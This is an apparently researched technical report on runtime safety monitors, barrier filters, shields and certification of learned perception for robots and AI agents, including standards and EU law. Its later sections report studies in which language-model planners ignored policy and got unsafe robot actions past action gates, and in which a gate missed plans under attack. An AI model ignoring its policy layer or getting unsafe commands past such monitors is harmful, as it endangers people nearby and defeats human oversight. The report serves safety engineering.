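Here $u$ is the command, $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition lets the machine approach the edge, but more slowly as it gets closer.

The one-dimensional case shows how this works. A robot drives straight at a stationary obstacle, with gap $d$ and a minimum permitted gap of 0.5 metres. Set $h = d - 0.5$. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed, so $\dot{h} = -v$. Substituting this into the condition gives $-v \ge -\alpha(d - 0.5)$, or

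$$v \le \alpha(d - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a measured gap of 1.5 metres, the robot may drive at up to 1.0 metre per second. The filter leaves a command of 0.4 metres per second unchanged and lowers a command of 1.2 to 1.0. If the robot always drives at the highest permitted speed, the gap is 0.87 metres after one second and 0.64 metres after two. The gap keeps shrinking towards 0.5 metres but never reaches it.

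If the sensor is wrong and the true gap is 1.1 metres, the limit should have been 0.6 metres per second, so the filter has approved a speed two-thirds too high. If the sensor keeps overstating the gap by 0.4 metres, the robot will end up about 0.1 metres from the obstacle. The filter's log will show no violation, because its computed value of $h$ will stay positive throughout. A designer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.4 metres can subtract that amount from each reading before calculating the limit, which gives the correct 0.6 metres per second here.

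The formula also assumes that the robot can brake hard enough to stay within the speed limit as it falls. A robot travelling at the limit must decelerate at $\alpha v$, which is 1.0 metre per second squared at the start of this example and within the warehouse robot's braking capacity of 1.6. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter would permit 2.0 metres per second at the same gap but then require a deceleration of 4.0, which the robot cannot achieve.

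If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the gap shrinks at $v + 1.5$ metres per second. When the gap is 1.5 metres, the permitted speed is $1.0 - 1.5 = -0.5$ metres per second, so the robot has to back away. If a rack is behind it, no command satisfies the condition, and the designer must decide beforehand what the robot does in that case.

### Predictive filters and shielding

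A predictive filter looks further ahead by searching, at every step, for a complete path that starts with the desired command and ends somewhere the machine can safely remain. If it finds one, it allows the command. Otherwise, the machine follows the last safe path the filter found. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even an untrusted program can propose these paths, because a trusted check accepts or rejects each one before the machine uses it.

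Shielding usually works with a finite list of states and actions. The designer computes in advance which actions could let a later event force a violation, and the shield removes those actions from the controller's choices. In a warehouse, a shield might keep a robot out of a dead-end aisle because another vehicle could block the exit. RoboGuard's automaton doesn't account for what other vehicles might do. Researchers also use shields to block dangerous actions while a model learns by trial and error.

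Monitors can also check a command's effect on the whole mission, since a command can pass a collision check and still make the rest of the mission impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

The table compares these designs with a gate that only permits or denies.

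| Design | What it calculates | What happens to an unsafe command |
|---|---|---|
| Permit-or-deny gate | Whether the command satisfies the rules now | The gate blocks it, but earlier motion may continue |
| Simplex switch | Whether the trusted controller could still recover after the next step | The trusted controller takes over |
| Barrier filter | How quickly the machine may approach the limit | The filter makes the smallest sufficient change |
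| Predictive filter | A complete path to a safe condition | The machine follows the last safe path |
| Shield | Which actions keep every violation avoidable | The shield removes it or substitutes a permitted action |

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. It resembles Simplex, with the pilot as the untrusted controller.

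Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. When the path meets this buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The recovery is always the same manoeuvre, which makes it easier to verify and familiar to pilots.

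In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times, and at about the third call Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues credit the system with the save, and the Air Force has released the video. The save is persuasive evidence that the design works in service, because the pilot could not have recovered the aircraft himself, but a single case cannot establish how often the system would fail to prevent a collision.

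The developers had to keep the system from intervening too early. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot and to prevent collisions. Not interfering ranked above preventing collisions because a pilot who finds the system annoying can switch it off. During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so.

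To define "too early", researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They measured how much time remained at that point until the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. The developers used these flights to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds left counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The student descended at an average of roughly 900 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 1,350 feet.

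Auto GCAS also switches itself off in some situations, including landing, aerial refuelling and the failure of a subsystem it relies on. If it stayed on after a navigation fault, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Switching off is reasonable when a conscious pilot can take over. On an unattended robot, doing the same would leave the agent's commands unchecked, so the robot would need to stop or use another protection.

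### ASTM F3269

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for this approach in uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and a second edition in 2021. The first edition follows the Simplex pattern. It focuses verification mainly on the monitor, the switching logic and the recovery controllers, so a developer can use a complex controller that would be impractical to certify directly.

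In commercial aviation, a failure with unacceptable consequences must have a probability of no more than about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Flight testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low for a learned controller. Verifying a small switch and a fixed recovery manoeuvre is far more practical, so the industry has a strong reason to want monitors that can override the controller.

F3269 also covers aircraft with several recovery functions, such as one that avoids the ground and another that avoids no-fly zones. Hobbs and colleagues note that two limits may be at risk at the same time. One experimental system deals with the most serious risk first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might climb away from the ground into forbidden airspace. Combining the functions can produce a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and makes the software harder to verify. Following an aviation standard doesn't give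 a factory robot a performance level (PL) under ISO 13849.

### Filters around vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, researchers have put barrier filters between vision-language-action models (VLAs) and robot arms. Much of this work uses $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm must complete household tasks without disturbing a nearby obstacle.

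*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the benchmark and a filter called AEGIS. At the start of each task, a vision-language model identifies the most important obstacle. Other software finds it in the camera images and uses depth readings to fit an ellipsoid around it. The filter then adjusts each command to keep that ellipsoid from touching a second one around the gripper.

AEGIS fits its obstacle ellipsoid only once, so it cannot follow an obstacle that moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the obstacle at every step. The paper also identifies a part of the VLA's network whose activity reveals which object the arm is reaching for, and its filter treats everything else as an obstacle. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) also tracks the hazard, and it protects the wrist and forearm as well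 as the gripper.

| Test | Collisions without filter | With filter | Tasks completed without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, stationary obstacles, simulated | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles, simulated | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Agarwal, stationary and moving hazards, simulated | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

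The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over four groups of tasks. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different movements and definitions of a collision. In Agarwal's simulated tests, for example, any episode in which the hazard shifted by more than a millimetre counted as a collision. When only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard were counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

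Every filter prevented more than half of the collisions, and on average the arm completed about as many tasks as it did without a filter, or more. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement in their test to fewer collisions, because an unfiltered arm can knock over an obstacle that then hides the object the arm needs.

The averages hide lower completion rates on some tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, AEGIS reduced completion from 54.3% to 46.3%, and the filter from Park and colleagues reduced it from 63.5% to 45.5% with moving obstacles. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, where it behaves erratically. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Failing a task without hitting anything is still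 better than a collision, but the robot's owner may be tempted to turn the filter off.

Results also vary greatly between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes across eight scenes with household objects. The paper's own method ranged from 46% to 100% and averaged 84%, compared with about 75% for AEGIS, but its episodes took about 50% longer.

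### What each guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that AEGIS identifies the right obstacle and fits an ellipsoid that encloses it completely. These assumptions often fail in practice, so the proof is compatible with the collisions that occurred in 31% of their episodes. For example, AEGIS removes stray readings by discarding the 20% of depth points furthest from the centre, some of which may belong to the obstacle. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm.

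Better sensing would not prevent all of the remaining collisions. In one of Agarwal's moving-hazard tests, the filter reduced the collision rate from 46.0% to 22.4%, and giving it the exact shape and movement of the hazard lowered the rate only to 18.4%. The remaining collisions probably occur in part because the filter doesn't protect the elbow and upper arm and uses an approximate model of how the joints move.

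A filter with accurate sensing can still fail if its model of the robot's motion is wrong. The filter in *VLPSA* (2026) covers the robot's whole body and assumes that the arm follows the velocities it is given. This assumption fails when the arm touches something and contact forces push it off course. The filter can then lose control of the arm's distance from an obstacle when contact has already made the situation worse.

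The guarantee also requires disturbances such as wind or a slippery floor to stay within a known bound. If a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's braking, the distance it needs to stop from 1.2 metres per second grows from 0.75 to 1.20 metres. A monitor designed for dry concrete would switch 45 centimetres too late. Designers can calculate the recoverable set for the worst floor they expect, but the robot will then drive more slowly on good floors too, and the guarantee still won't cover anything worse than they expected.

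The hazard must also be expressed as a set of states. This is easy for "stay half a metre from the rack" but harder for "don't hand the patient something they're allergic to", which depends on facts that a position and a speed don't contain. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains filters that accept a constraint in words. These filters reduced collisions, but those that worked from images still had high collision rates on two tasks and were less reliable than those given the true positions of obstacles. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, Agarwal's filter protected the wrong object because the vision-language model had supplied a plausible but incorrect name for the hazard.

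According to Or, a barrier function cannot determine by itself whether the state estimate is valid or whether the site's policy permits the action. A filter that relies on one can therefore contribute to a silent failure, in which the robot acts on a wrong estimate of its surroundings as if it were correct.

### When a monitor counts as a safety function

A monitor may count as a safety function if a risk assessment assigns it a specific hazard and engineers show that the whole chain, from sensor to final element, meets the required performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL). The proof about the filter covers only part of the logic, so the assessment must also cover the sensors, the processor, the brakes and the assumptions behind the motion model. The monitor must also be independent of the agent's software.

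A monitor also needs a safe response for when it cannot find an acceptable command. If Agarwal's filter cannot find a command that satisfies its constraints, it logs the problem and sends the VLA's original command to the arm. This is acceptable in an experiment, but it removes protection in what may be the most dangerous situations. Park and colleagues instead specify an emergency stop, which is a better starting point for an arm that is safe when stationary.

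A monitor that relies on a model of the robot's motion can qualify when it runs on a safety-rated scanner and a safety controller. Speed-and-separation monitoring is an example.

The experimental filters are far from that standard. Agarwal's filter reduced simulated contacts by a factor of about four, while IEC 61511 requires a tenfold reduction from an independent protection layer. The comparison is rough, because IEC 61511 is for process plants and the filter was designed to protect objects on a table. A robot maker could still use such a filter to prevent damage and reduce protective stops, but the safety functions would have to meet their required levels without it.

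## Whether a learned model can be part of a safety function

The experimental filters in the previous section relied on learned models to identify what the arm should avoid. Some robot makers want to use learned perception in the certified protection too, so that a neural network helps decide whether a person is close enough for the robot to stop. The dispute is mainly about whether anyone can show that such a network fails rarely enough.

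### What a door switch cannot recognise

A robot arm in a fenced cell can stop whenever anything enters, so its door switch and laser scanner don't have to recognise objects. They can't tell a child from a pallet, a knife from a spoon, or a cup of boiling water from an empty one.

This matters more where people and robots share a room. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 in which humanoids bring residents water for their pills and hand them coffee. A robot could never hand over the cup if it stopped whenever something came within half a metre, but it could scald somebody if it ignored everything that close. To do this safely, it has to recognise the hand and the cup, and perhaps that the coffee is hot.

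Designers can sometimes remove the hazard instead of relying on learned perception, for instance by using a lidded cup or an arm too weak to hurt anyone. The case for learned perception is stronger where the hazard is part of the job, as when a robot passes a knife to a cook.

### Errors without a broken part

When a relay contact welds shut, an engineer can find the weld and estimate how often that happens, but a neural network can miss a person while every component works as designed. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, so an engineer cannot find a line of code that made it detect a man standing up but miss him kneeling.

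Engineers usually allow for uncertainty by adding a margin. A crane that holds two tonnes in a test will hold one tonne in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this doesn't carry over to software, because software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. They were writing about ordinary programs, but the point applies at least as well to a neural network that reads camera images.

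Conditions also change after the tests, such as when staff put on winter coats or a lamp fails. NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for learned perception, acknowledges that when the lighting dims unexpectedly, the model's accuracy "can no longer be assured".

The network's own confidence doesn't solve this because, as Or puts it, a model's likelihood is not a safety certificate. A detector that gives "no person" a score of 0.98 may be wrong much more than 2% of the time in a building unlike those it was trained on.

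### Three million hours without a failure

A network that has stopped learning still has a failure rate, even though it typically gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that a fixed program's errors occur at random times because its surroundings supply inputs unpredictably. The failure rate therefore depends on both the detector and the building it operates in.

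If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a detector with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving it:

$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

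For a limit of $10^{-6}$ per hour, the upper end of the band for PL d, this is about 3 million hours.

| Rate to show (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ (PL c) | 1 million | 114 years | 42 days |
| $10^{-6}$ (PL d) | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| $10^{-7}$ (PL e) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-9}$ (the figure for aviation) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

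If the detector fails once during the test, the total test time required for PL d rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours, provided that the engineers leave the detector unchanged. If they correct it, they lose much of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run of the changed program without a failure can give confidence that the correction has introduced no new fault. The problem is probably worse with retraining than with a small change to ordinary code, because retraining can alter a network's behaviour on images unrelated to the original mistake.

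Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should expect after $t_0$ hours without a failure. For someone with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 10,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 10,000 and a 1% chance of another million. An observer who already believed the system was excellent will calculate higher odds, but those odds will rest mostly on that earlier belief. In one example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the claim before testing starts.

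Butler and Finelli worked with a much stricter target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They call rates between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ per hour "moderate", and PL d falls in that range. Their title is therefore a poor argument for ruling out all learned safety functions. A maker with 1,000 robots could collect 3 million hours of operation in about four months, but a few weeks of trials with a dozen robots can't support a claim of PL d.

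### A gate that misses one hazardous plan in 40

For a check that only matters when something dangerous comes up, it is easier to count the dangerous occasions than the hours. Assume that an agent proposes a hazardous plan once in 100 hours. This is an invented rate, and the real one would depend on the agent, the job and whether anybody is attacking the system. Suppose also that a learned gate misses 2.5% of these plans, roughly the share that RoboGuard let through under the strongest attack prepared in advance. The rate of missed hazardous plans is then:

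$$\frac{1}{100} \times 0.025 = 2.5 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per hour}$$

This is 250 times the limit of $10^{-6}$. A single robot running continuously would carry out a hazardous plan about every five and a half months. Not every such plan would injure someone, since the aisle may be empty.

To get under the limit at this proposal rate, the gate could miss at most one hazardous plan in 10,000. Testers could show this with 95% confidence if the gate caught every one of about 30,000 hazardous plans. This would take far less time than testing for 3 million hours, because the test skips the uneventful time between hazardous plans.

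Butler and Finelli calculated how much less testing time a system needs when it receives inputs less often. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing to meet their aviation target, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. A gate that judges a plan every few minutes could benefit from this reduction, unlike a person detector that judges ten images a second, although the detector's maker can test many copies in parallel.

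The 30,000 plans must also resemble the ones the robot will meet, in roughly the same proportions. Ten rewordings of one attack are closer to one test than to ten. An attacker searches for plans that the gate misses and then repeats them, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to how often the gate will fail under attack.

### Fleet data, simulation and injected faults

Robots already in service can provide the hours of testing that a laboratory can't. A manufacturer can install a new detector on robots that already have certified scanners, and record the detector's decisions without letting them affect the robot. When the scanner registers an obstacle and the detector doesn't, an engineer can check the images to decide whether the detector missed a person.

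Robots may soon accumulate operating hours quickly. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. If they all ran the same detector around the clock, they would accumulate 3 million hours in a day and a half. In practice they come from different makers, work in different places and receive software updates. If a maker with 1,000 robots retrains its detector every month, each version runs for a total of 730,000 hours, and even a perfect record supports only a rate of $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is PL b. The maker would need about 4,100 robots to show PL d before the next version arrived.

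Misses also have to be recorded. If nobody is hurt and no other sensor notices the person, the log looks the same as if no miss had happened. If the records capture only half of the misses, the required hours double.

Makers will want to use the misses they find to improve the detector, but this progress slows down. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Progress slows because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If rare scenes in a warehouse follow a similar pattern, most of the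 remaining danger will come from situations that the fleet has seen once or never.

Simulation can produce more of these situations. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The doubt is then about the test harness, which feeds inputs to the program, and the oracle, which determines the right answer. For a person detector, the oracle is fairly easy because the simulator records where it placed each person. The inputs are harder, because the images have to look like those from a real camera with a wet lens, and somebody has to think of simulating a worker curled up behind a pallet.

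Engineers can also inject faults, for example by freezing the camera, covering part of the lens or flipping bits in the memory that holds the network's weights, and then check that the robot reaches a safe state. If they draw 299 faults at random from the kinds they expect and the robot handles every one correctly, they can claim with 95% confidence that it handles at least 99% of such faults. These tests are clearly needed, because degraded images badly affected GPT-6.1 Sol in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But they don't help with the kneeling man, because his case involves no fault to inject.

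### False stops

A detector usually produces a score, and its maker chooses the threshold above which the robot stops. A lower threshold misses fewer people but causes more false stops. A miss rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the false-stop rate at the same threshold, since a detector that reports a person in every image has a miss rate of zero.

Very small error rates add up quickly. At ten images a second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour. If it raises a false alarm on one image in 100,000, the robot stops unnecessarily about three times in an eight-hour shift.

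The robot could wait for two alarms in a row before reacting, as a watchdog can wait for several missed heartbeats, but this removes only the false alarms that don't persist. A coat on a hook that looks like a person in one image will look like a person in the next. Staff who lose time to these false alarms every day may disable the detector, as people do with other safeguards.

### Conventional safety software lacks this proof too

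A supporter of learned detectors could complain, with some justification, of a double standard. Manufacturers don't run the program in an ordinary safety controller for 342 years before selling it. Assessors accept the program largely because its developers followed the practices that IEC 61508 recommends for the relevant level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the people who rely on that standard still didn't agree on what following those practices shows about a system's dependability.

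A good record with earlier products doesn't fill the gap. Suppose a maker has trained five detectors by the same method and all five met the target. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who knows nothing else: after $n$ successes out of $n$, the chance that the next product also succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For the sixth detector, that is 6/7, or about 86%. They think the formula is optimistic because successive products differ more than it assumes.

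The double standard still seems partly justified. Two door contacts have only four combinations of open and closed, so an engineer can check the logic for all of them and reasonably believe that it contains no mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as evidence about the "probability of perfection", which is different from evidence that a failure rate is low but not zero. Nobody believes that a person detector is perfect, so its maker has to defend a specific non-zero failure rate, and counting failures is the only good way to do that.

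### Adding a stop and cancelling one

How much evidence a learned detector needs depends on what its output can do. Take a robot with a certified scanner and a learned person detector. Let $s$ be true when the scanner reports that the way is clear, and $m$ when the learned model does. An engineer can connect them to the motors in two ways:

$$\text{motion allowed} = s \wedge m \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{motion allowed} = s \vee m$$

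If the machine may move only when both the scanner and the model detect no one, the model can add a stop but never cancel one. If it may move when either detects no one, the model can cancel a stop from the scanner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scanner misses one person in 10,000 and the model misses one in 100.

| Arrangement | When the robot stops for a person | People missed per million |
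|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | The scanner detects the person | 100 |
| Model can add a stop | Either one detects the person | 1 if the misses are independent, 100 at worst |
| Model can cancel a stop | Both detect the person | About 10,000 |

If the model can only add stops, it can't prevent a stop that the scanner would trigger. Only the scanner then has to meet the required performance level, so the maker can add the model without proving its miss rate. The scanner has to stay independent of the model, and the model's "clear" signal has to turn off if the model crashes.

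This arrangement has limits. An added stop can be dangerous on a machine that isn't safe when stationary. A maker might also be tempted to shrink the scanner's protective zone because the model "usually" catches people earlier, and the scanner's rating would then no longer be enough. Most importantly, the design doesn't solve the problem for the jobs that most need learned perception, such as the care-home job, because in those jobs the model has to be trusted to permit motion. The humanoid can't hand over the coffee if the scanner stops it at half a metre, so somebody has to let the model overrule the scanner or do without the scanner.

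### NVIDIA Halos and Agility's person detection

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is one of the most developed attempts to build learned perception into a certified system. This account of it relies entirely on information from NVIDIA. The system runs on IGX Thor, a computer module with main processors that run the AI and a separate "safety island" that has its own power, clock and connections. NVIDIA rates the safety island as capable of SIL 3. That rating covers the electronics and how NVIDIA developed them, but not whether a network on the main processors recognises a person.

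NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors tend to mistake the trailer's walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Halos adds cameras in the loading area, and four pieces of software work in sequence:

1. A learned perception system detects and tracks people and vehicles, and reports events such as a worker entering the loading area.
2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
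3. A third program combines the events from several cameras, and discards reports that are uncertain or late.
4. A simple state machine on the safety island decides what the forklift may do.

When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the state machine mutes the onboard safety system so the forklift can work at full speed. If a worker walks in or the monitor detects a problem, the state machine turns the system back on.

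This is the "or" arrangement. Muting is an old technique. Light curtains on packing lines often switch off briefly to let a pallet through, but they normally rely on simple sensors to recognise the pallet. Here a learned model's report that nobody is present removes a protection. If a worker enters once an hour while the protection is muted, the cameras and the monitor together can miss at most one entry in a million to stay within $10^{-6}$ per hour, and NVIDIA's account gives no miss rate. The monitor helps with dim light and steam, but it may not react when the network misses a person in a clear, ordinary image. Discarding late reports also needs care, because a late report could be the one about the worker.

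NVIDIA describes the forklift design as a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Inspecting a concept comes before certifying a finished product with a measured failure rate.

Agility is building IGX Thor and the Halos software into its own person-detection system for Digit, its humanoid. An NVIDIA laboratory, accredited as an inspection body, is to inspect Digit's safety software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and a technical report on AI. An outside agency then decides on final certification, which helps because NVIDIA is inspecting a product built on its own platform. Digit has not yet been certified, so it shows only that a company is attempting a learned safety function.

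### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

The technical report used in Agility's inspection, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Digit's person detection is an example of the first case, and a scanner that stops an agent's robot is an example of the second. A technical report sets no requirements, so a maker can't comply with it as it can with ISO 13849.

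A series called TS 22440 is meant to go further. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, in May 2024. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, Britain's standards body, describes a second part with guidance on methods and architectures for the same three cases. The third part contains worked examples, and the voting period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. NVIDIA still called the series "upcoming" when it announced Halos in June, and says it convenes the work. A seller of learned safety systems therefore has a leading part in setting the requirements for such systems, although companies often supply the experts who write standards.

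### The EU's Machinery Regulation

EU law permits learned safety functions but treats them as a high-risk category. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory and warehouse robots but not aircraft or ordinary type-approved cars. The European Parliament's summary lists six product categories that an outside body must assess before sale. Two involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The preamble cites opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data as the reasons.

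The detailed requirements in the European Union's consolidated text would constrain an agent as well as a detector. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those data for a year. These rules are hard to reconcile with a detector that keeps learning while in use, unless the manufacturer can limit what the detector might learn.

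Whether a network that stopped learning before sale needs the outside assessment is less clear, and makers would probably ship a person detector in that form. The assessment doesn't apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes programmed functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rules. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance business, argues on its blog that trained models count as self-evolving because they evolved during training. That reading isn't legally binding, but a maker who assumes it is wrong risks having to seek an assessment after the product is finished.

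The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, largely removes machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for a safety component under the AI Act and for the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation.

An amendment reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* obliges the European Commission to write into the Machinery Regulation requirements equivalent to those the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months after January 2027, assessors may therefore have to judge learned safety components under the Regulation's general requirements, before the specific ones apply. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. IBF Solutions' *Amendments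 for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery is planned.

### Guidance for operators of industrial plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical processes in places such as power stations and waterworks. The guidance advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings, that people should remain responsible for the outcome, and that operators should plan for the AI system to fail.

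This is advice, not law, and it is written mainly for operators of critical infrastructure rather than robot makers. It is firmer about language models than about narrower kinds of machine learning. An operator who followed it could still use a language model to write the rules for a policy layer, as RoboGuard does, as long as something else stopped the machine when a person was in danger.

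## How robots, drones and road vehicles combine the layers

The ways to stop a machine when its agent goes wrong depend largely on how the machine behaves without power. Designers of robots, drones and road vehicles can all put a policy check above a separate protection, but these protections differ in what they sense and how they act.

### A robot arm and a can of compressed air

In a robot cell run by an agent, commands pass from the learned model to the policy layer, then to the motion controller and the motor drives. The safety controller is separate from this chain and has its own sensors and its own way to remove torque from the motors.

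*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven models in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. Its five unsafe requests included "put the can on the burner", where the can held compressed air, and putting a lithium power bank into a pot of water. The paper's main conclusion is that a model's refusals in chat do not carry over to controlling a robot.

The model could refuse this command. If it doesn't, the policy layer receives a call such as "place object 4 at these coordinates". That layer can deny the call only if a rule forbids heating pressurised containers and some component has identified object 4 as one. Such gates let some unsafe actions through. In *LEASH* (2026), 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate when GPT-6 Luna planned the robot's task, and 13 passed with Gemini 4 Argon, which sometimes ignored the policy.

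The motion controller then checks whether the arm can reach the burner, and the safety controller checks speeds and distances. If the burner is within reach, the arm is moving slowly and nobody is nearby, both checks pass and the arm puts the can on the heat. The danger comes from the burner, which the arm's safety functions don't measure. An engineer who foresaw this danger could fit an interlock that keeps the burner off while the agent controls the arm.

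If the agent swings the arm towards a technician instead, the safety controller needs only the measured distance to stop it.

### ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO published a thorough revision in February 2025. The previous edition required PL d and Category 3 for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition largely replaces this requirement with a default level for each safety function. A designer can depart from the default after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

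| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when a person presses the button | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a guard or sensor protects against | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when a technician releases a hand-held switch | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

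The emergency stop has the lowest level in this list, which fits its role as a backup for the other protections. The speed limit of 250 millimetres per second gives a technician time to react. If a stop takes 0.3 seconds to begin, the arm moves 7.5 centimetres before then, compared with 30 centimetres at 1 metre per second.

According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the standard accepts SIL 2 with fewer than $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour as an alternative to PL d with Category 3. This limit equals about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous operation, which is stricter than the PL d minimum of one in about 114 years.

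Class I covers very weak robots that, on a reasonable assessment, pose no significant hazard, and PL b is usually enough for them. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II, which keeps the higher requirements.

An agent can undermine power and force limiting, one of the standard's methods, without exceeding any speed limit. This method lets a robot work without a fence, provided that contact with a person stays below set limits for force and pressure. The limits depend on whether the person can move away or is clamped in place. Pressure also depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. A force of 100 newtons produces 20 times as much pressure through a metal edge of 0.05 square centimetres as through a pad of 1 square centimetre. An assessment that assumed a padded gripper is therefore wrong once the agent picks up a screwdriver.

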